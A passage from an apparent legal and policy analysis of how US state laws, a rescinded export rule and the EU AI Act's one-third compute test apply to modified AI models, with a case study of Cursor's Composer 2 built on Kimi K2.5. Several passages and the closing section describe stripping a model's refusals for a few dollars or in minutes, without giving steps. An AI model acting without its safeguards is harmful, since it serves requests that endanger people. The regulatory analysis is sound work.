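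Large companies outside the AI industry would be worse off. Suppose a hotel chain with revenue of $5 billion fine-tunes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations so that it can answer guests' questions. If the original compute counts toward the chain's total, the chain must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, from 2028, have a yearly audit in Illinois. These duties are heavy for a harmless change, especially since the hobbyist had almost none for a dangerous one. This is another reason to count only the modifier's own compute, although doing so would exempt the hobbyist as well as the chain.

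### The export-control rule

A federal rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration dealt with the modifier's compute more directly. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The bureau called compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

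The rule exempted published weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and considered the best closed models more powerful than open ones. It judged that, for now, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. It also wanted people to be able to fine-tune open-weight models for useful purposes.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the result private has made a closed model, so the bureau needed a rule for companies that modify open models. It exempted models built on published weights unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10²⁵ instead of 2.5 × 10²⁵, but the regulation itself uses the higher figure. Some people have reported a limit of 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent, which appears in neither place.

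The regulation does not make clear what the 25 per cent is a share of. It refers to operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry has two notes with that number. One defines operations as all those used in training a model. The other concerns the number needed to match the most advanced published model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reads the 25 per cent as a share of the training of the most advanced open-weight model. The choice between these readings makes no difference until the relevant total passes 10²⁶ operations, because 25 per cent of any smaller total is less than 2.5 × 10²⁵.

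The model with 8 × 10²⁵ original operations and 3 × 10²⁵ added ones has a total above 10²⁶, and the addition is above the rule's limit. The modifier would therefore generally need a licence to export the weights if it kept them private, but not if it published them, so the rule would not have applied to a person who stripped an open-weight model and posted the result.

The rule also covered distillation. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating those data and, if that model's weights were private, the operations used to train it. A small model distilled this way from a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have passed the threshold immediately. This closed the loophole in principle, but a company that distils a competitor's closed model usually cannot know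 how much compute the competitor used.

Exporters were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

### Federal law and the state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the three state laws or passed a general rule on modified models. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court or Congress intervenes.

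| Rule | Trigger | Number | Responsible party | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Dangerous abilities, or easy modification to show them; compute for the reporting duty | More than 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for mainly biological data) | Company developing the model | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Fine-tuning a covered model | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | Modifier above both limits; original developer for derivatives | Vetoed September 2024 |
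| California SB 53 | Total training, including later modifications | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Whoever trained the model; probably not a modifier that adds less than 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, with slightly less certainty | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
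| Federal export-control rule | Further training of published weights, if the result stays private | Added training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent, whichever is higher; total of at least 10²⁶ | Exporter of the modified weights | Never enforced |

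## The European Union's one-third compute test

The American state laws leave it unclear whose compute counts when one company modifies another's model. Under European regulators' test, the modifier generally takes on duties for the modified model if its own training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

### The gap in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems people build from them. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act puts the most advanced models in a stricter category, models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must also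 test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 adds that a modifier's duties should cover only the modification. But the Act does not say how large a change must be before the modifier becomes a provider. Without a threshold, anyone who fine-tuned a model and sold the result might have had to comply.

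The European Commission filled the gap in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties on model providers began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission alone enforces the duties on model providers, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

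### The standard and the fraction

The Commission drew on its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". This is close to a functional test because it depends on what the model is like after the modification.

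The Commission then added an input test as an "indicative criterion", which a modification meets if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to matter to regulators and to companies that build on it. Such a modification will also have used a lot of new data, so the duties on copyright and training data are relevant. And if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission thinks its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect that risk. These are sensible reasons for a threshold, but they would support a quarter or a half as well as a third.

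The Commission set fixed thresholds for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The 10²³ figure comes from the guidelines' approximate cutoff for counting a model that generates text as general-purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹², or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for modifiers is 10²⁴ FLOP. Three modifiers then train all the weights further. The costs below assume, as before, a rented chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for $2 an hour.

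| Modification | Added tokens | Added compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0002 per cent | $8 |
| Specialising in contract law | 10 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.2 per cent | $8,000 |
| Heavy continued training on code | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 40 per cent | $1.7 million |

Only the third modifier meets the test. The number of parameters appears in both the original compute and the added compute, so it cancels out:

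added compute ÷ original compute = (6 × parameters × added tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = added tokens ÷ original tokens

For ordinary further training, the test therefore depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold because it wanted to treat models of different sizes equally. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters takes ten times as much compute as fine-tuning one with 10 billion on the same data, so a fixed threshold would catch the modifier of the larger model much sooner.

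The disadvantage appears with the largest models. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a modifier can add up to 2 × 10²⁵ without passing the one-third threshold. That is twice the amount at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch has systemic risk, and it costs about $28 million at the prices above. A company that spent that much on modifying a model would very likely change its capabilities substantially.

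The fixed thresholds have the opposite effect. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model keeps its training compute secret and nobody can estimate it, the threshold falls from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A modifier that trains on 60 billion tokens, 1.2 per cent of the number used to train the original model, would then exceed it. Modifiers therefore have a reason to choose models whose developers disclose the training compute, or at least the number of training tokens.

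The one-third test covers the American example in which one company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 3 × 10²⁵, because the addition is 37.5 per cent of the original compute. It does not cover every similar case. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵, so the modified model may belong in the systemic-risk category. But the original model was below that limit and the modifier added only 22 per cent, so nobody has the duties that come with systemic risk unless the Commission relies on the broader standard.

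### Control over the weights

The test applies only to a modifier that is separate from the original provider and does not act on its behalf. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model over the internet supplies the data, but the original provider keeps the modified weights, so the provider may count as the modifier. Someone who modifies an open-weight model has their own copy of the weights, so there is rarely any doubt about who the modifier is.

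The Commission treats a model's original provider differently from others who modify it. Fine-tuning or distillation by the original provider generally continues the same model's lifecycle instead of creating a new model, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from an Italian law project. The provider's existing duties continue, however much compute it adds.

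A company can also become a model's provider without changing any weights. This happens if a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use and distribution in the EU, and the company then builds the model into a system it sells in the EU. The Commission assigns the role to that company because it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to have a provider.

### The modifier's duties

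Under recital 109, the duties for an ordinary model cover only the change. The company that trained on 2 trillion tokens of code would document that training, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. It wouldn't have to reconstruct how the original developer trained the model. If it released the result under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and basic information about the model, it wouldn't need the technical documentation but would still need the copyright policy and data summary.

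The duties are much heavier if the original model was in the systemic-risk category. The Commission then presumes that the modified model is also in that category, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the obligations for such models, including risk assessment and incident reporting. Publishing the weights does not exempt the modifier from these obligations. The modifier can try to persuade the Commission that the modified model lacks the capabilities that justify the stricter rules.

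Some modifiers escape these duties even above the threshold. The duties apply only to those who place a model on the market, which means supplying it, even for free, in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a model might not be covered. Recital 97 also exempts a company that uses its own model only internally, if the use is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights and does not involve a systemic-risk model.

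For now these duties affect few modifiers. The Commission said in July 2025 that few modifications might meet the test, which it called "primarily forward-looking". It expects the number to grow as modifiers use more compute.

### When compute and risk diverge

The table shows the indicator's main weakness, which is that it can miss dangerous modifications that use little compute. Removing a model's refusals for about $8 may make it far more dangerous, but takes only roughly 1/170,000 of the compute needed to meet the test. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to plan cyberattacks could also fall far below the threshold if the original model already has most of the necessary knowledge.

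Conversely, a modifier can use a lot of compute and achieve little. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, repeated the same fine-tuning many times, varying only the random choices made during training. In one case they used 2,000 examples to train a language model to detect false answers. All 59 runs used essentially the same amount of compute, but 12 fell below the required accuracy, and several of those did little better than chance. These were small models and small training runs, so the failure rate can't be used to predict how often a modification costing millions of dollars would fail. But the experiment shows that the same amount of compute can produce different results even when only the random choices in training differ.

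The outcome in such cases depends on whether the fraction or the standard takes priority. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the fraction as the rule, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. Law firms have generally read the guidelines more cautiously. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls significant change the core test and the fraction a rule of thumb, though in its example of a modifier that becomes a provider, the change meets both. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, treats the fraction as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute is not the only possible trigger.

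The law firms' reading is better. The Commission also used the phrase "indicative criterion" for the 10²³ FLOP threshold that identifies general-purpose models, and explained that, in exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can count as general-purpose or one above it can fail to count. The guidelines also call for case-by-case assessment. On this reading, a modification that uses little compute but greatly increases systemic risk can make the modifier a provider.

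The Commission would still find it awkward to act on that reading. A modifier that used 0.2 per cent of the original compute could quote the FAQ in its defence. The guidelines also give no way to recognise a significant change except by counting compute, so the modifier could reasonably complain that it had no warning.

### Responsibility below the threshold

If the modifier does not become a provider, Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for the modified model, even though it did not make the change. The Commission's reasoning about systemic risk partly supports this view. The Commission shifts the duties to a modifier partly because the original provider could not have foreseen so large a change. This implies that the original provider should consider smaller changes that it can foresee, and every developer of an open-weight model can foresee that someone will remove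 the model's refusals.

An original provider may never learn what a modifier did. The Act does not require modifiers to report changes to the provider, so Orrick recommends contracts that require them to do so, allow audits and compensate the provider for fines. Such contracts suit a company with a few paying customers but are of little use to one that has published its weights. Strict licence terms can also disqualify the provider from the open-source exemption. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but a ban on removing a model's refusals is harder to fit within that exception because the Commission also expects an open-source licence to let anyone alter the model freely.

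Orrick sees an exception where a modifier sells the model under its own name, which under the Blue Guide can make a company responsible for a product. If selling under its own name were enough to make a modifier a provider, nearly every commercial modifier would become one and the one-third test would have little effect. The Commission says a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, which suggests that the name alone is not enough.

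Like SB 1047, the guidelines do not explain whether successive changes are counted together. Three companies could each add a fifth of the original compute in turn without any of them passing a third. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total of their own changes. That would not help when several companies modify a model in turn, since each may not know how much compute the others used.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, propose a way to address dangerous modifications that require little compute. Their paper, *The regulation of fine-tuning*, combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that the modification creates or increases. They would use the same concept of substantial modification to decide who counts as a manufacturer under the EU's Product Liability Directive. They also suggest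 keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can check whether it produces the same harmful output. This is easy with open-weight models because the original file usually remains available.

Their proposal addresses the right problem but loses the main advantage of the fraction. A modifier can calculate its share of compute in a few minutes, whereas searching for consequences requires expertise that a small company may lack, and two careful people may reach different conclusions. A behavioural test with a fixed threshold might be more predictable.

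### The separate rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover AI for listed purposes, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy and human oversight.

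Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so, becomes its provider. The original provider must then give the new one information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

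Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, is the most detailed discussion of these rules. In one of its examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to assess existing employees for promotion, adds their performance reviews and has it analyse video recordings of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer makes a substantial modification if it only retrains the system on the past year's applications, or only lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist, which requires no training but may change who gets an interview.

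Under the purpose test, someone can also become a provider without changing the model's weights. A company that turns a general-purpose chat system into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has only written instructions for the model. CERRE considers it uncertain whether an employer becomes a provider when its human resources staff use the same chat system to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. A strict reading would make many ordinary employers providers.

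The definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes, so retraining counts only if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment, as Choi and colleagues point out. Two companies could therefore retrain identical systems in the same way, and only the one that had not planned for it would need a new assessment. The exclusion is defensible if assessors have actually examined the planned changes, but CERRE notes that it lets providers choose strategically how broadly to write the initial assessment.

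Identifying which system has changed can also be hard. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to another, which monitors patients afterwards and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. The first vendor improves its risk scores in a planned update. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it with, and it may miss patients in danger although nobody has modified it. A regulator looking at each system separately might find no substantial modification.

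CERRE recommends official guidance that covers changes to models, added tools, altered safeguards and weaker human oversight. Measuring compute would reveal little about most of these. CERRE also suggests that regulators might periodically check whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, a question the model guidelines leave open. It generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in that result, were among the members that gave the project support or input. CERRE states that its author worked independently.

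The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. Systems already in service by then will come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. The postponement makes modification more important, because a company can keep an old system outside the rules by leaving its design largely unchanged. This could discourage some useful improvements.

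Even when these rules apply, they will not cover a general chatbot merely because someone has removed its refusals, since chatting is not a listed high-risk purpose. The Omnibus does include one narrow ban that depends directly on safeguards. It prohibits AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to Mayer Brown, the ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems placed on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent it. A company that removed those measures from an image generator and sold the result could therefore break the law however little compute it used. But the ban applies to systems, so its effect on a person who publishes only the weights is less clear.

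### Adoption and enforcement

The one-third test has remained in place so far. BioDiritto dates the guidelines' formal adoption to November 2025, with the test unchanged, and CERRE still relied on the July 2025 text in June 2026. The Commission has reserved the right to change its approach as technology and the market develop.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers, prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when those are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. These discussions may resolve a dispute quickly, but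 they produce no court ruling on whether a modifier that used less than a third of the original compute can still be a provider.

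## Cursor's Composer 2: a commercial model built on Kimi K2.5

When the Commission published the one-third test in July 2025, it expected few modifications to meet the test. One that almost certainly did is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Anysphere launched on 19 March 2026. Most people call the company Cursor, the name of its code editor. The launch announcement did not mention that Composer 2 had started as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, the Chinese company that later released Kimi K3.

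A developer known as Fynn found out within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed the editor's internet traffic through a program that displayed each request, and one request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, soon confirmed the connection. He said that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

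### The further training

Cursor considered three open-weight models as a base, all of them Chinese, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It chose Kimi K2.5 because it had strong general results and ran efficiently on Cursor's equipment.

Cursor began with heavy continued training on a large collection of text, mostly code. It used most of this phase's compute on passages of about 32,000 tokens, then moved to passages of up to 256,000 tokens so the model could work with large codebases. It then briefly trained the model on particular coding tasks.

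Cursor then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming problems in a close imitation of a Cursor session, where it could edit files, run commands and search the web. The model made several attempts at each problem, and the training program adjusted the weights to favour the better attempts. Cursor also rewarded good style and clear communication, and penalised the model for taking too long over easy tasks. For tasks too long to fit in its memory, the model learned to summarise its progress and continue from the summary.

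The scores below are percentages. Those for Composer 2.5, the next version, come from Cursor's *Composer* page.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, measured by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, measured by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | – |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairs to real software) | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

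On a harder edition of CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 52.2 and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2.

How much Composer 2 improved on its base depends on the test and on who ran it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is 8.6 points using Cursor's score for Kimi K2.5 but only 0.7 using Moonshot's. The gain on CursorBench is 25 points, but Cursor wrote that test and trained the model in the same software it used for testing. Synopticon Research, an anonymous website, cites a test on a web-programming framework in which the score rose from 19 to 76 per cent. Together, the results show a significant change in coding ability. But a modifier who wanted to deny it could cite the 0.7-point gain, which helps explain why the Commission also wanted a number based on compute.

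### How much compute

Cursor's technical report gives no total for training compute, but Moonshot's reports allow a rough estimate for the base. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot built it from an earlier model, which it had trained on 15.5 trillion tokens according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). It then trained a nearly finished version of that model on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, and on 0.7 trillion tokens of longer material, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). That makes about 31.2 trillion tokens:

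6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.12 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This figure includes Kimi K2's training because Moonshot made both models, and the Commission treats further training by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. The formula leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning and the extra compute needed to process long passages. Together, these would have to add about two-thirds to the estimate for the base model to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

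If the base accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, Cursor added three times as much compute as Moonshot had used. That is nine times the EU threshold, which is one-third of the base's compute. For Composer 2.5, Cursor states that 85 per cent of the compute went into its own training. The remaining 15 per cent went into the base, so Cursor added about 5.7 times the base's compute (85 ÷ 15), or 17 times the threshold.

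| | Base (FLOP) | Added by Cursor (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Added ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 |

Cursor's percentages are the weakest part of this calculation. Robinson did not say whether the quarter of compute he attributed to the base included the training of the original Kimi K2. If he counted only the later stage, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Cursor added about 9 × 10²⁴. That is 1.5 times the compute of the whole base and still 4.5 times the threshold, and the total falls to 1.5 × 10²⁵. Cursor may also have added more than the calculation assumes. VentureBeat mentions a "4x scale-up" in compute, which Synopticon Research takes to mean that Cursor added four times the base's compute, not three.

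The chart for Composer 2.5 is clearer about the base because it lists Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 separately. Zhijian Jun, in *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, reads their shares as 7.5 per cent each. Equal shares are consistent with Moonshot's token counts, which are nearly the same for the two stages. The chart is less clear about what the remaining 85 per cent covers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 file as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks (practice problems that software generates). The 85 per cent might include the computation used to generate those tasks, or some of the work done for Composer 2.

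"Compute" may not mean FLOP. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* describes the 85 per cent as a share of the compute budget, which could be measured in money or chip hours. Chips often work less efficiently during reinforcement learning than during ordinary training, so a share of hours could overstate the share of operations. But the estimate for Composer 2 would have to be nine times too high before the modification failed the EU test.

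### The same facts under American law

None of the American rules would have treated either version as a newly regulated model, because they look for much larger totals.

| Rule | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test | Met; Cursor becomes a provider if the model is general-purpose | Met, by a wider margin |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered, because neither the base nor the total passes 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered, for the same reason |
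| California SB 53 | Not a frontier model, because the total is below 10²⁶ | Not a frontier model, for the same reason |
| Federal export-control rule (never enforced) | No licence needed; the addition and the total are both too small | No licence needed; the addition exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵, but the total is below 10²⁶ |

These answers are fairly reliable for Composer 2, because the total would reach 10²⁶ only if the base model took more than four times the estimated compute. They are less certain for Composer 2.5, where two and a half times the estimate would be enough.

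SB 1047 would have treated the two versions differently if Cursor had added the same amounts of training to a covered model. At the chip prices assumed earlier, Cursor's additions would cost about $25 million for Composer 2 and $47 million for Composer 2.5. Composer 2 would have been a derivative, leaving the original developer responsible, because its 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of added training is below the bill's 3 × 10²⁵ limit for fine-tuning. Composer 2.5 would have been a new covered model with Cursor as its developer, although Cursor made both versions from the same base in much the same way.

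The export-control rule could also apply to a company that sends weights abroad without selling them to anyone. During reinforcement learning, Cursor sent updated weights to computers in the United States and Europe that ran the model's attempts at the practice problems. If the model had exceeded the rule's thresholds, the transfers to Europe would have required a licence or an exemption.

Cursor may soon pass the American thresholds with a model trained from scratch. It is training a larger model with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, which is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the comparison is with Composer 2.5. Since there would be no earlier model, nobody would need to decide whose compute counts as the base.

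### Whether a coding model is general-purpose

The EU's duties for model providers apply to Cursor only if Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. Kimi K2.5 clearly is one, since it did well on most of Moonshot's tests, which covered mathematics, science questions, images, video and computer use. Cursor then specialised it for coding, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, treats Composer 2.5 as a specialist model.

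But Composer 2 can still generate text, and its training took far more than the 10²³ FLOP above which the Commission normally considers such a model general-purpose. Programming is also a broad activity. Cursor's customers use the model to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs, and they may ask it for software for anything from accounting to chemistry, so the Commission would have good reason to call it general-purpose. Testing the model on subjects unrelated to programming would help settle this, but Cursor's published results are about coding.

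A ruling the other way would have the odd effect of letting a company escape the duties of a model provider by making a larger change. The Commission's standard is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, and narrowing a model does that. But if Cursor had narrowed Kimi K2.5 so far that it was no longer general-purpose, the rules for model providers would not apply to the result.

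Cursor sells Composer 2.5 only as part of its own products, but paying customers use the model, so it is not exempt as an internal tool.

### Who controlled the weights

Moonshot said in its statement that Fireworks hosts both the reinforcement learning and the model itself when it runs. This matters because control of the weights may determine who counts as the modifier under the Commission's guidelines.

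According to the technical report, Cursor's training computers calculated the weight changes after each step and uploaded them to shared storage. Fireworks' computers downloaded the changes and used the updated model to produce more attempts. Both companies had copies of the model, but Cursor decided how its weights changed. Moonshot had already published the original weights and seems to have had no part in the training. Cursor is the most plausible modifier, and Fireworks looks more like a contractor.

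Cursor also says it has trained Composer on its customers' reactions and released improved versions several times a day. If Cursor is the provider, these updates would probably be part of its own model's lifecycle, so it would not need to repeat the one-third calculation for each one.

### Systemic risk when the base was below the limit

The Commission's guidelines cover cases where someone heavily modifies a model that already has systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 probably did not reach the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the AI Act presumes such risk, but Composer 2 probably did.

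The presumption depends on the compute used to train a model. Moonshot's and Cursor's training both produced Composer 2's weights, so the natural reading is to add the compute from both. Cursor could argue that only its own compute should count, because recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification. This argument would not help on the main estimate, because Cursor's own 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the limit of 10²⁵. It would matter on the lower estimate, where Cursor added 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and only the combined total is above the limit.

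Adding the two is the better rule. Recital 109 concerns the information a modifier has to provide, and the risk from a finished model doesn't depend on how many companies trained it. Counting each company's share separately would also leave the same gap as the American state laws.

If the presumption applies, Cursor took on the stricter duties, including an assessment of the model's risks. That assessment would matter because a coding model might help with cyberattacks. Kimi K2.5 scored 41.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding known weaknesses in real software from a short description, and further training in programming may have raised that score.

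### Tracing the base model

Fynn's discovery depended on a mistake. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it again. If the company had given the file a different name, the public might not have learned in March that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5.

An investigator with both sets of weights could compare them directly and check whether the two models have the same structure. But Cursor keeps Composer's weights private, so outsiders can only compare the models' answers, and heavy retraining may remove many of the similarities. Measuring the compute from outside is even harder, and the quarter and 85 per cent figures both come from Cursor. To apply the one-third test, a regulator therefore needs the power to demand records from the modifier.

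Commercial pressure discourages companies from disclosing their base model. Cursor was worth $29.3 billion, and VentureBeat suggests this valuation depended on its reputation as an AI research company. Many American customers are also wary of Chinese technology. But EU law gives modifiers a modest reason to name the base model, because a company that claims to have made the whole model would have to document all of it, not just its changes.

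Moonshot's licence is another reason. It is the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence, with one added condition for products that have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Such a product must "prominently display" the model's name on its user interface, according to Moonshot AI's text for Kimi K2. The version for Kimi K2.5 uses the newer name, and the condition covers derivative works. Given its value, Cursor very probably earned more than $20 million a month, so VentureBeat asked whether it had broken the licence. The answer depends partly on whether the arrangement with Fireworks had separate terms. Moonshot called the use authorised and made no complaint.

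The clause would have told users where Composer 2 came from, but it is a poor substitute for a legal duty. Only the copyright holder can normally enforce it, and Moonshot had more to gain from the publicity than from a dispute with a prominent customer. The clause also exempts small modifiers and does not require anyone to disclose how much they changed. Moonshot can rewrite the terms for each model, and it released Kimi K3 under a different licence in July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

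Cursor named Kimi K2.5 openly when it launched Composer 2.5.

### The official response

No regulator appears to have taken public action over Composer 2. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and it may have held private discussions with Cursor.

Congress has shown more interest. On 29 April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation into the security risks of Chinese models, including open-weight ones (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, and the Anysphere letter focused on Composer 2 (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*). The chairmen asked both companies why they had chosen these models and what contact they had had with the Chinese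 developers (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). In July the chairmen extended the inquiry to the delivery company DoorDash, while acknowledging that such models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The committees can demand information but cannot decide whether Composer 2 is legally a new model. Their concern also differs from the Commission's. Cursor's three-quarters share of the compute may be a good reason to make the company responsible for the model, but it does not prove that a flaw in Moonshot's original has been removed.

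## Models with their safeguards removed

Removing a model's refusals takes almost no compute, whereas Cursor added roughly three times the compute that had gone into its base model. The removal may add no knowledge, but afterwards the model will do things for users that it used to refuse. A test based on added compute does not detect this change, and a test of the model's knowledge may not either.

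### Time, cost and number of copies

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026). Both models were more than a year old by then.

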